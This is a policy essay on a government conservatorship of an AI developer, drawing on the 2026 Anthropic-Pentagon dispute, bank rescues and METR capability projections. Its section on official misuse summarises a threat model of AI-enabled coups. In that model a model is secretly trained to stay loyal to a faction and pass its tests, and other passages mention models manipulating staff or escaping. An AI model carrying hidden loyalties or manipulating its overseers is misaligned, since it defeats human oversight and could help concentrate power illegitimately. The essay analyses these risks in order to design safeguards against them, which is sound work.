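The computing bills come due in the same weeks, and the conservator can pay them, renegotiate the contracts or cancel them. Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how closely the developers and cloud companies depend on each other. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, a stake worth a reported $60.6 billion by February 2026, and Anthropic buys Amazon's chips and cloud services. Amazon could stop much of Anthropic's work by withdrawing its machines, but that would ruin its own investment. This gives a conservator some room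 to renegotiate. Paying on time is still wise at first, because the conservator doesn't yet know which machines the company could spare, and a supplier that loses confidence may suddenly ask for payment in advance.

Customers react quickly to government action, even when it stops short of a takeover. In early 2026, when the government declared Anthropic a security risk, more than 100 business customers contacted the company to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. Officials made the alarm worse by overstating what they had done. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*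 reports that government lawyers later told a judge that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

The conservator can quickly issue a general statement that business will continue. A guarantee of service for a fixed period costs more, but hospitals need one, as they would in a receivership. All customers need to know who can now read their data, and the conservator should promise that no agency will get it without the legal process required before the conservatorship. Customers may keep their old contracts while sending new work elsewhere, so the conservator should watch new business more closely than cancellations.

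The conservator needs advisers. The company's own researchers know the most but may defend their own projects, and a rival's engineers have a conflict of interest. The government has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research study how models fail. Academic fame is a poor basis for choosing advisers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The conservator should hire two groups that don't depend on each other and ask them to put their disagreements in writing.

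The conservator's staff will also be tempted to use the company's model for advice, or at least to summarize thousands of documents. If the model's behavior is in doubt, they should use another company's model.

### Decisions that shape the company

Within a month or two, the conservator has to decide what the company will build and for whom.

| Decision | Cautious default | Reason to go further | Sign of failure |
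|---|---|---|---|
| Start a new training run | Finish only the runs under way | Without new models, the company soon falls behind | Someone raises a risk limit just before a model would exceed it |
| Release a model or give it more access | Wait for outside tests | Customers move to rivals that release sooner | No model ever fails a test |
| Accept military or intelligence work | Keep existing contracts on existing terms | The emergency may be a war, and the work brings in money | An agency and the conservator agree on terms that no outsider sees |
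| Change how models behave | Correct errors and publish each change | The old managers may have trained in a dangerous flaw | Answers about politicians change and nobody explains why |

A conservator's hardest decision is whether to train more capable models. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical team to present a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, to a board of experts before training begins, after its main phase, before staff use the model, and whenever the model gets more access. Work could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a conclusive safety case may be impossible for very advanced models and concludes that pauses are likely.

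A national project could accept those pauses more easily than a conservator could, because a government that ran all frontier development could set one limit without worrying that a less careful rival would exceed it. A conservator at one of several developers has the same competitors as the old managers, plus a duty to preserve the company. As a compromise, the conservator could train models up to the level that rivals already sell, since pausing below that level would protect hardly anyone, and require a safety case for anything more capable. The company would then always be slightly behind its rivals, which seems acceptable under a temporary caretaker.

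Pausing should be much easier than proceeding. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, even a junior engineer could halt a training run, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. A designated manager would carry out the halt, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. An employee could abuse this power to sabotage the company, but an hour-long false alarm would do little harm.

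Changes to a model's behavior are easier to hide. Developers train models to refuse some requests and to handle political questions in particular ways. To change a finished Claude model, engineers must train a replacement, so reviewers could put the same few thousand questions to both models and compare the answers. But the commercial version of Claude also has separate safeguards that can intervene while someone is using it, and a conservator could change those without any training. Reviewers would have to test the whole product repeatedly, and could still miss a change that affects only a few people or takes effect on one particular day.

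### How officials could misuse the company

While a bank's conservator controls money and loans, an AI developer's conservator controls many customers' private conversations and systems that can persuade people, sift through surveillance records and break into computers. The most likely abuses are ordinary. An official might ask what a journalist has typed into the chatbot, or want it to describe a government policy more favorably.

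Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, and enough refusals can defeat them. Davidson and colleagues argue that this protection disappears once AI can do these jobs, and that a small group could then seize power in three ways. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside an AI project could train a model to be secretly loyal, so that it passes its tests and then helps the people it is loyal to after the army has installed it. Or a few people could keep the most capable system for themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion and hacking to gain power.

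A conservatorship would make it easier to monopolize the best system. The conservator would decide who may use the company's strongest model and could cite the emergency to justify keeping it from everyone else. The old managers could also have kept a model to themselves, but they didn't have the government's police powers or secret files. Competing developers would limit this danger as long as their models were about as good and the government didn't restrict those models too.

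The effect of conservatorship on secret loyalties is less clear. A takeover gives outside inspectors a rare chance to look for a loyalty that an executive planted years earlier, and they might find it. But the conservator then controls the training and may choose the inspectors, so it could plant a loyalty of its own. Doing so would probably still take the help of several researchers, any of whom could object, unless AI agents already did most of the research.

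A conservatorship would remove one obstacle for a president who wanted to replace soldiers and officials with an obedient model. The president would normally have to persuade a company to build it, but under a conservatorship an appointee could order the work. The army would still have to buy the system, install it and learn to trust it, which could take longer than a short conservatorship.

No one has carried out a coup like this, and the argument depends on AI that can replace most of the people a coup needs. But its main point, that the people who might refuse are a safeguard and a takeover removes some of them, also applies to less capable systems.

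### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best evidence of how the US government uses its power over an AI developer comes from its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

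In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet reliably run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If Anthropic is right about the law, a promise to use a model only lawfully protects people less than it appears to.

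On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might compromise military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed the company that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

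Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. The first column of the table describes the California ruling. The second is based on *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the appeals court opinion.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 military procurement law | A 2018 supply-chain security law |
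| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful because the matter was urgent |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, 2–1 |

The two rulings conflict more on the facts than on the law. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about whether the government was punishing Anthropic for what it said or for what it refused to sign. The emails and social media posts quoted in the California order suggest retaliation was at least part of the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same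 label.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the California ruling.

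Under a conservator, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would probably never have become public. The Pentagon would have asked for new terms, and a government appointee would have signed them. Federal officials likewise negotiated with each other over the funding of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Anthropic sued five days after receiving the formal notice, but a conservator usually controls the company's right to sue.

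The dispute also casts doubt on how independent a conservator would be. Within days of the president's order to all agencies, the head of the FHFA, the conservator of Fannie and Freddie, announced that the agency was "terminating all use of Anthropic products". The FHFA, a housing regulator, was following the order and had no military reason to stop using them.

Judges may also be slow to intervene in wartime. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference in how the military gets AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. If judges took the same view of a conservator's decisions, an improper military use could continue for months before they ruled on it.

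### The case against private control

The government's supporters think the dispute shows the opposite. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage, and that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight wars. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, told the California court that Anthropic had wanted the military to phone the company for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its two restrictions. But voters would have good reason to object if a company did want such a role.

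Nobody elected the heads of the AI companies, and an executive could train a secret loyalty into a model at least as easily as an official could. Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI projects among the people who might attempt a coup. The appeals judges noted that Anthropic shapes how each new version of its model behaves and that the military can't use old versions forever, though they accepted that the company had no way to switch off a model the Pentagon already had.

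These are good reasons not to leave the companies alone, but weaker reasons to put a company under the officials who want to use its models. An executive has no army or prisons, and the government can prosecute an executive or halt a model. The company can refuse a contract and sue. A conservatorship ends the separation that lets each obstruct the other. Belfield suggests a project shared by the United States, its allies and private companies, which he thinks would be less prone to misuse than one run by a technology giant or a single state. More partners would mean more people able to object. Such a project would take far too long to set up in an emergency, but the same reasoning applies to a conservatorship. If the company can no longer refuse the government, the law has to give someone else the power to do so.

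### Safeguards during control

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends seven features for a national project:

- fast reporting of dangerous capabilities, with protection for staff who dissent
- rules for pausing work
- a board with binding authority
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk
- a group that prepares for diplomatic crises
- research on verifying treaties
- limits on research done by AI

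Most of these would help a conservator prevent accidents. They offer less protection against abuse by the conservator, and Hastings-Woodhouse treats concentration of power as outside the paper's scope. The board, for example, could stop an unsafe model but would stay out of decisions about strategic uses, so a model used to spy on journalists could pass its review if it had no technical faults.

A conservatorship therefore needs someone with authority over how the developer's AI is used, as well as over its safety. The same board could do both if Congress gave it the power to reject new government contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the board that oversees America's nuclear weapons facilities as a model. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. That board can't force the Energy Department to follow its advice, so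 an AI board would need stronger powers. Appointing the AI board's members would take months, and a judge would have to approve new uses in the meantime.

**Divided authority over weights.** No one person should be able to copy, retrain or remove the weights. Congress could give one key each to the conservator, the company's head of security and a custodian appointed by a judge, and require any two of them to agree, so that a single refusal would not paralyze the company. The conservator must not be able to dismiss the other two, since that power could give the conservator sole control of the weights. A shutdown should need only one key, because a mistaken shutdown is easier to correct than a leak. Grogan argues that holding the weights benefits a government because no supplier can take them away, so it can use them on its own terms. For the same reason, other agencies should get no copies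 during a conservatorship, since they could go on using them after every restriction on the conservator had ended.

**Outsiders should be able to check the company's records.** The company should record each use of its unreleased models, each change to training and each government request for customer data. If every entry includes a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, and someone outside the company holds a recent copy, nobody can delete an entry without being detected. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the 2008 bank rescues, with its own technical staff. A president can remove an inspector general, so the judge should get the records too. The auditors also need security clearances and access to the military's own systems. Anthropic, for example, can't see the risk scores that a monitor gives each request in the version of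 Claude built for national security work.

**A ban on new state uses.** The simplest rule is that government agencies may do only what their contracts allowed on the day before the takeover. A new agency, a new purpose or a dropped restriction would count as a new use. Officials who took over the company because they needed its model for a war will object, but they could still buy from its competitors, or ask the board for an exception and explain why it can't wait. A bigger weakness is that the rule preserves whatever the company had already agreed to. Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", so the rule might restrict little at many developers. The law should also list a few things that no agency may do with a company under conservatorship, such as mass surveillance of Americans, covert political persuasion and work for an election campaign.

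**Human approval of changes to training.** A conservator could use AI agents to alter a model without involving any researcher who might refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse wants limits on automated research mainly so that people can keep up with it. In a conservatorship, those limits would also preserve the role of people who can refuse. Two named employees should understand and sign every change to how a model behaves.

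**Protected reporting by staff.** Employees will usually be the first to learn of an abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a process like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel must examine a technical objection and the employee can appeal. A representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. Current law protects federal contractors' staff who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, which is hard to prove about a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone. A "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a disaster less likely is a better standard for accidents. Abuses of power, such as spying on a journalist, need separate wording because they may not endanger anyone's health.

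It also matters who receives the report. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time needed to warn the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Such a system would work well if a model were escaping, but it would be useless if the White House had ordered the abuse. Staff therefore also need a way to report to the judge and to members of Congress from both parties. The conservator should need the judge's permission to dismiss anyone whose report is still open.

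## What could be handed back to the owners, and what could not

Even if every safeguard worked, with no misuse by officials and no leaked weights, and a judge ended the conservatorship after a year, the owners would get back a different company from the one the government took. The damage at Nexperia similarly outlasted the Dutch minister's order.

At Anthropic, it isn't obvious who "the owners" are. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, describes a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and generally elect a majority of its board. Under the plan, a company formed by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Neither the trust's powers nor the founders' votes carry a right to profits, which belong to the other shareholders. A government could compensate those shareholders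 with money, but it would have to restore the trust's powers in full, and the founders' votes might go back to people who by then worked somewhere else.

Measuring what a developer lost because of a takeover requires a record of its condition on the first day. It also requires a guess about what would have happened without the takeover, since a developer close to bankruptcy would have lost staff and customers under its old managers too. The best available comparison is probably with rivals over the same months. Someone other than the conservator should write the first-day record, because making the developer's initial condition look worse would make the conservator's results look better.

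| Asset | Record on the first day | Compare at the end | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every known copy, plus a sealed copy of each model | Copies and transfers since then | Copies that nobody logged |
| Research staff | The people each team considers hard to replace | How many remain, against departures at rivals | People who stay but stop trying |
| Unpublished methods | A sealed, dated description of each | When rivals began using them | Rivals who found the same method themselves |
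| Computing contracts | Prices, capacity and delivery dates | What the same capacity would cost now | A lost place in a supplier's queue |
| Customers | What each one uses and how long it is committed | Usage, against growth at rivals | Whether they would still trust the company with something vital |
| Investor confidence | Share price and borrowing costs | Changes, against those at rivals | Fear that has spread to the rivals |
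| Place among rivals | Scores on a fixed set of outside tests | How long ago the best rival had the same scores | Rivals' unreleased models |

### Weights and unpublished methods

The conservator can return the weight files unchanged if someone sealed a copy before anyone retrained the models, but it can't guarantee that nobody else has them. Access logs can prove that someone copied the files, but clean logs don't rule this out, and good security during the conservatorship only makes a hidden copy less likely.

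A method can leak when one person explains it to another, which leaves no log. Anthropic's dealings with METR suggest how much a developer values such secrets. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have other reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much the redacted information was worth. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have been hiding an embarrassing result.

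A conservator and its technical advisers could see all of this evidence on the first day. Owners can sue someone who misuses a trade secret, but only if they find out about it. Methods would also leak if many researchers resigned, because they would take what they know with them.

### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

The best evidence of how fast a lab's staff can turn against new management comes from a dispute at OpenAI that involved no government. Around noon Pacific time on Friday, November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company's president and three senior researchers resigned within hours. On Sunday the board appointed an outsider as chief executive, and dozens of employees announced they were leaving. Microsoft, a major investor, then hired Altman to lead a new research group.

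By the end of Monday, about three and a half days after the board fired Altman, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was back by Wednesday, and newcomers held two of the three seats on the interim board.

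These numbers are evidence of a threat that most of the staff never had to carry out. In the text published by ABC13, the employees wrote only that they "may choose to resign". Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, so signing carried little risk. Many also had money at stake, because the dismissal had endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some presumably signed because their colleagues had. Nobody knows how many would have left if the board had held out for a month.

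A conservator could avoid much of this by keeping a popular chief executive. That is sensible if the company has merely run out of money, but it isn't possible if the chief executive was the reason for the takeover. Staff might be more forgiving of a government that acted on a danger they had seen for themselves, whereas OpenAI's directors had told employees little beyond the accusation that Altman was not "consistently candid".

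OpenAI now has about 4,500 employees, too many for any one company to absorb in a weekend, but a rival wouldn't need them all. If jhallard is right that a handful of specialists separates a leading lab from an average one, a few dozen job offers could erase most of a leading lab's advantage. Such offers come quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that on the Monday of the OpenAI crisis, the head of the software company Salesforce promised to match the pay of anyone who defected. An audit should therefore count the hard-to-replace people separately, since a lab could keep 95 percent of its staff and still lose everyone who knows how to run its largest training jobs.

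### Customers, computing contracts and investors

OpenAI's customers started looking for alternatives just as quickly. More than 100 contacted Anthropic over that weekend, Palazzolo reported in The Information, and others approached Google Cloud and Cohere, a smaller developer. OpenAI later said it had not lost a single customer, but *OpenAI turmoil pushes customers to diversify* describes companies that kept their contracts while planning to send some future work to competitors.

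That crisis lasted five days, and a year would give customers much more time to move. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, which is less than two months of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

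Anthropic has much less freedom to leave its own suppliers. By November 10 it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing and some running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver. Some of the rest is more flexible, since about $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the total at the time, came with termination rights or unmet conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

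These contracts are valuable to a growing company but a burden to one that has stopped training. Computing is scarce, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. A conservator could reduce the burden by dropping the short-term capacity first. If the contracts allowed it, the conservator might even rent out some of the long-term capacity at a profit.

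If Anthropic's machines were leased out, the most likely tenants would be its rivals, and the owners might return to find the machines training a competitor's model until the lease ended. Canceling the contracts for the machines would save more money, but the owners would then have to wait again for capacity and pay whatever the price was by then.

Investors quickly regained confidence in OpenAI in 2023, and its share sale went ahead after Altman returned. A government takeover would probably worry them for longer because officials could take over that company again, or another one. If so, shares in every AI developer would fall, and an auditor who compared the company only with its rivals would underestimate the loss.

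### Six and twelve months without training

METR's main measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to about 27 hours.

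Suppose that a leading developer starts level with its best rivals, stops training on the day of the takeover and has no better model in reserve, while the rivals keep improving at METR's pace. After *t* months, the rivals' models can complete tasks 2^(*t*/3.6) times as long as the developer's, or 3.2 times as long after six months and 10 times as long after twelve. The developer's models would still be at 27 hours, while the rivals' would reach about 86 hours after six months (a little over two working weeks) and about 270 hours after a year (nearly seven working weeks).

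| Assumption changed | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Rivals' horizon doubles only every 5.5 months | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
| Rivals progress twice as fast | 10 times | about 100 times |
| The developer has an unreleased model three months ahead | 1.8 times | 5.7 times |

The slower pace is the estimate for closed models in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The faster one is hypothetical but not absurd. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research. METR's range for this speed-up is about 1.3 to 3 times. If better models keep speeding up research, a lab that stops training also loses that speed-up.

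After a six-month freeze, a developer that resumes training and matches its rivals' pace stays six months behind indefinitely. To catch up within a year, it would have to make 18 months of progress in 12, which means doubling its time horizon every 2.4 months.

Free models would also catch up with the frozen developer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each downloadable model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. On December 3, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If those gaps hold, anyone could download a model as good as the frozen developer's best product after about three months, and an American one after about six. Mozilla, using METR's data, puts the lag at 4.4 months. Once free models caught up, the developer could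 still charge for reliable service, but it couldn't charge extra for a better model.

Anthropic would still have to pay its bills during a freeze. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, and it has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months from the end of September. The estimates below compare these commitments with revenue before subtracting staff pay or any other costs.

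| Revenue during the freeze | Total for 12 months | Shortfall against commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter level | $68 billion | $3 billion |
| Falls 10 percent each quarter | $52 billion | $18 billion |
| Falls 30 percent each quarter | $30 billion | $41 billion |

Anthropic could survive any of these for a year, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, though a bank might not let a conservator use the credit. But the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. If the amount left after the first year were spread evenly, it would come to about $117 billion a year, 1.7 times present revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its expectations, but a year without new models would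 presumably be worse than that. The owners would get back a solvent company with contracts sized for a much bigger one. A developer that was short of cash when the government took control might not last the year.

The doubling time is the most reliable part of this calculation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Within that range, the six-month gap would be a factor of 2.9 to 3.6. The hours are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The rivals' 86 hours might be anywhere from 37 to nearly 200.

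Task length is also a poor guide to value, because the same multiple can stand for very different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is less of a problem for today's models, because Fithian's curve is close to a straight line outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes.

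A more damaging criticism is that tests exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data from inside two developers, using the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The forecast horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, customers would notice a frozen developer's decline later than the formula suggests. Some might not notice for a long time, since Mozilla finds that either a closed or an open model can handle tasks of under eight hours. For example, a hospital that uses a model to summarize patients' notes doesn't need one that can work alone for seven weeks.

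### A freeze or a stronger model

If the conservator keeps training at the rivals' pace instead of freezing development, the owners lose little ground. But a government that took charge of a model capable of 27-hour tasks would, a year later, direct one capable of 270-hour tasks, gaining the factor of ten that the owners would have lost under a freeze.

A model that can do seven weeks of work on its own can replace more of the employees who might refuse or report an improper order than one that can do three days' worth. Officials who found the earlier, weaker model useful would probably find the later one harder to give up. And if the government took over because it feared what the developer was building, continuing the training would mean the government was building it instead.

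A freeze also has a political risk. Once the company has fallen far behind, its owners may no longer want it back at any price the government would consider fair, and officials could present permanent state ownership as a favor to them.

### Middle courses

**Continuing the service without new training** is affordable, at least at Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research, against revenue of $16.3 billion. As in a receivership, this would give hospitals a few months to move. It wouldn't work for much longer, since customers have less reason to stay once free models catch up. Competition is already forcing price cuts and discounts, which reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million in a single quarter while it was still releasing new models.

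The conservator could also limit researchers to safety work, such as testing existing models, checking them for hidden loyalties and improving safeguards. This would use some of the idle computing capacity and give safety specialists a reason to stay, but people who joined to build the next model would probably leave. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because some safety work makes models more capable. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it a better product and a more obedient tool for an official who wants one. A cap on the size of training runs would be easier to enforce than a rule about their purpose, though researchers could still find ways to get more out of small runs.

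A third option is the compromise suggested earlier, in which the conservator trains models only up to the level that rivals already sell. In Raschka's history of downloadable models, several major releases arrived about two to six months behind the closed models they matched, and a former leader with its staff intact should stay near the two-month end. At METR's pace, two months is a gap of about 1.5 times. The owners would get back a company that could plausibly compete, and the state would never hold a model much stronger than one it could buy. But the state would hold the weights, which officials could use without the safeguards that come with a rival's product. The rule also fails if rivals race ahead, because the limit rises with them.

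**A pause across all developers** would protect the company's relative position without giving the conservator a stronger model. It is also the only one of these options that addresses a danger common to every leading model. More than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading developers did not agree to a pause. A court might be asked to order one. EconoTimes reported that nonprofits in California sued in November 2026 to stop five groups of developers from building or deploying more capable systems.

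An American pause would not bind Chinese developers. If American labs stopped for six months and the maker of Kimi kept improving at the pace METR measured, it would catch up after three months and finish with a lead of about 1.8 times. It might improve more slowly without American models to learn from, but few presidents would want to rely on that. A pause would also impose heavy losses on companies that had done nothing wrong, which would be hard to justify just to be fair to the owners of one company in conservatorship. A government with the legal power to pause every developer would also have less need to take over any of them.

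If insolvency or a defiant management caused the takeover, matching rivals seems the best of these options. If the danger is the model, the conservator should stop training and accept the loss.

### How much loss is acceptable

Defenders of a freeze can fairly argue that losing a company's value matters little if the danger is real. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a takeover destroys $200 billion of value and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The takeover is worth it if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. Governments also close unsafe factories without promising the owners that their customers will come back.

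That reply works only if the takeover prevents more harm than a cheaper measure would. If a shutdown order would remove nearly all of the danger, only the remaining danger can justify the takeover's $200 billion cost. A government that relies on this reply also gives up the claim that the takeover is reversible for the owners. It should say so at the start and expect to pay compensation, because staff, customers and investors will decide whether to stay partly on what officials promise them.

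Another reply is that banks lose customers and staff too, and the FDIC still sells them as working businesses. Silicon Valley Bank had lost about a third of its deposits when First Citizens bought it. An AI developer that had lost many of its researchers could likewise find a buyer, though at a lower price.

But a bank's loans don't become outdated the way a developer's models do, and speed also helped. Silicon Valley Bank was sold in 17 days, and a freeze that short would leave a developer only about 11 percent behind by METR's measure. IndyMac took about eight months to sell, and in that time rivals' models would become able to complete tasks 4.7 times as long. Both banks' shareholders lost everything, so these cases support selling an AI developer quickly to someone else but offer little support for holding one for a year and returning it to its owners.

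## Terms that would make control end

President Truman's seizure of the steel mills is the only case below in which the owners got back roughly the company they had lost.

| Case | Form | Trigger | Duration | Exit | Company restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steel mills, 1952 | Presidential seizure | A strike hours away | About 8 weeks | The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure | Yes |
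| IndyMac | Receivership, then conservatorship of a new bank | Bank failure | 8 months | Sale | No |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Receivership and bridge bank | Run on deposits | 17 days | Sale | No |
| First Republic | Receivership | Bank failure | Hours | Sale | No |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Conservatorship | Housing crash; the boards consented | Over 18 years so far | None | Profitable, but still under control |
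| AIG | Controlling rescue | Ran out of cash | About 4 years | The state sold its shares | Partly; it was smaller and had new owners |
| Gazprom Germania | Trusteeship | Unapproved transfer and an order to liquidate | 7 months | State ownership | No |
| Rosneft Deutschland | Trusteeship | Business partners withdrew | Over 4 years so far | None | Running, but not under its owner |
| British Steel | Orders from ministers | The owner was about to let the furnaces go cold | No end date | No deal with the owner by the end of 2025 | Running at the state's expense |
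| Nexperia (minister) | Veto over major changes | Fear that production would move to China | 50 days | The minister suspended the order | No; the company had split |
| Nexperia (court) | Court-appointed administrator | Doubts about the management | 14 months so far | None | No |

Five cases of state control ended with the company in private hands: the steel mills, the three banks and AIG. Each time, someone able to run the company was ready to take it over. Nobody can fill that role for Rosneft Deutschland while sanctions last. But a willing buyer isn't enough, since investors would take Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on the right terms, and both remain in conservatorship.

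In those five cases the state also had little to gain by keeping control. The US government did profit from AIG, but mostly by selling its shares, so it had to give up control to collect the money. With Fannie and Freddie, it profits by keeping control. However, Germany earns nothing from Rosneft's refineries and still hasn't given them up.

An unresolved policy question may do more to prolong control. Columbia Business School blames the long conservatorship of Fannie and Freddie on confusion about where public policy should end and private capital begin. Germany has likewise never decided who should own the refineries. The steel mills are the exception, because the government gave them up under court order. The wage dispute was still unresolved when the Supreme Court ruled, and the workers then went on strike for about seven weeks.

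The last condition is that the company's customers and suppliers haven't come to rely on the state. Mortgage investors rely on the Treasury's promise to support Fannie and Freddie, and Rosneft Deutschland's exemption from sanctions depends on having a trustee. AIG's policyholders didn't rely on the state in either of these ways.

These cases are weak evidence for a general rule. Three of the five exits were bank sales under the same procedure, and it is easy to find patterns after seeing the results. The obstacles may be partly a result of long control as well as a cause of it, because a state that stays for eighteen years has time to find ways to profit and to make people depend on it. The conditions are still useful as a list of things for a law to prevent.

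### A date and a default

The draft terms below are for a federal law on AI conservatorships. They assume a judge appoints the conservator because a developer disobeyed a lawful order or can't pay its debts.

> **Fixed term.** The conservator's powers end 180 days after appointment. Congress can extend them by up to 180 days at a time, but only through a joint resolution that does nothing else. Nobody may appoint another conservator because of the same events.

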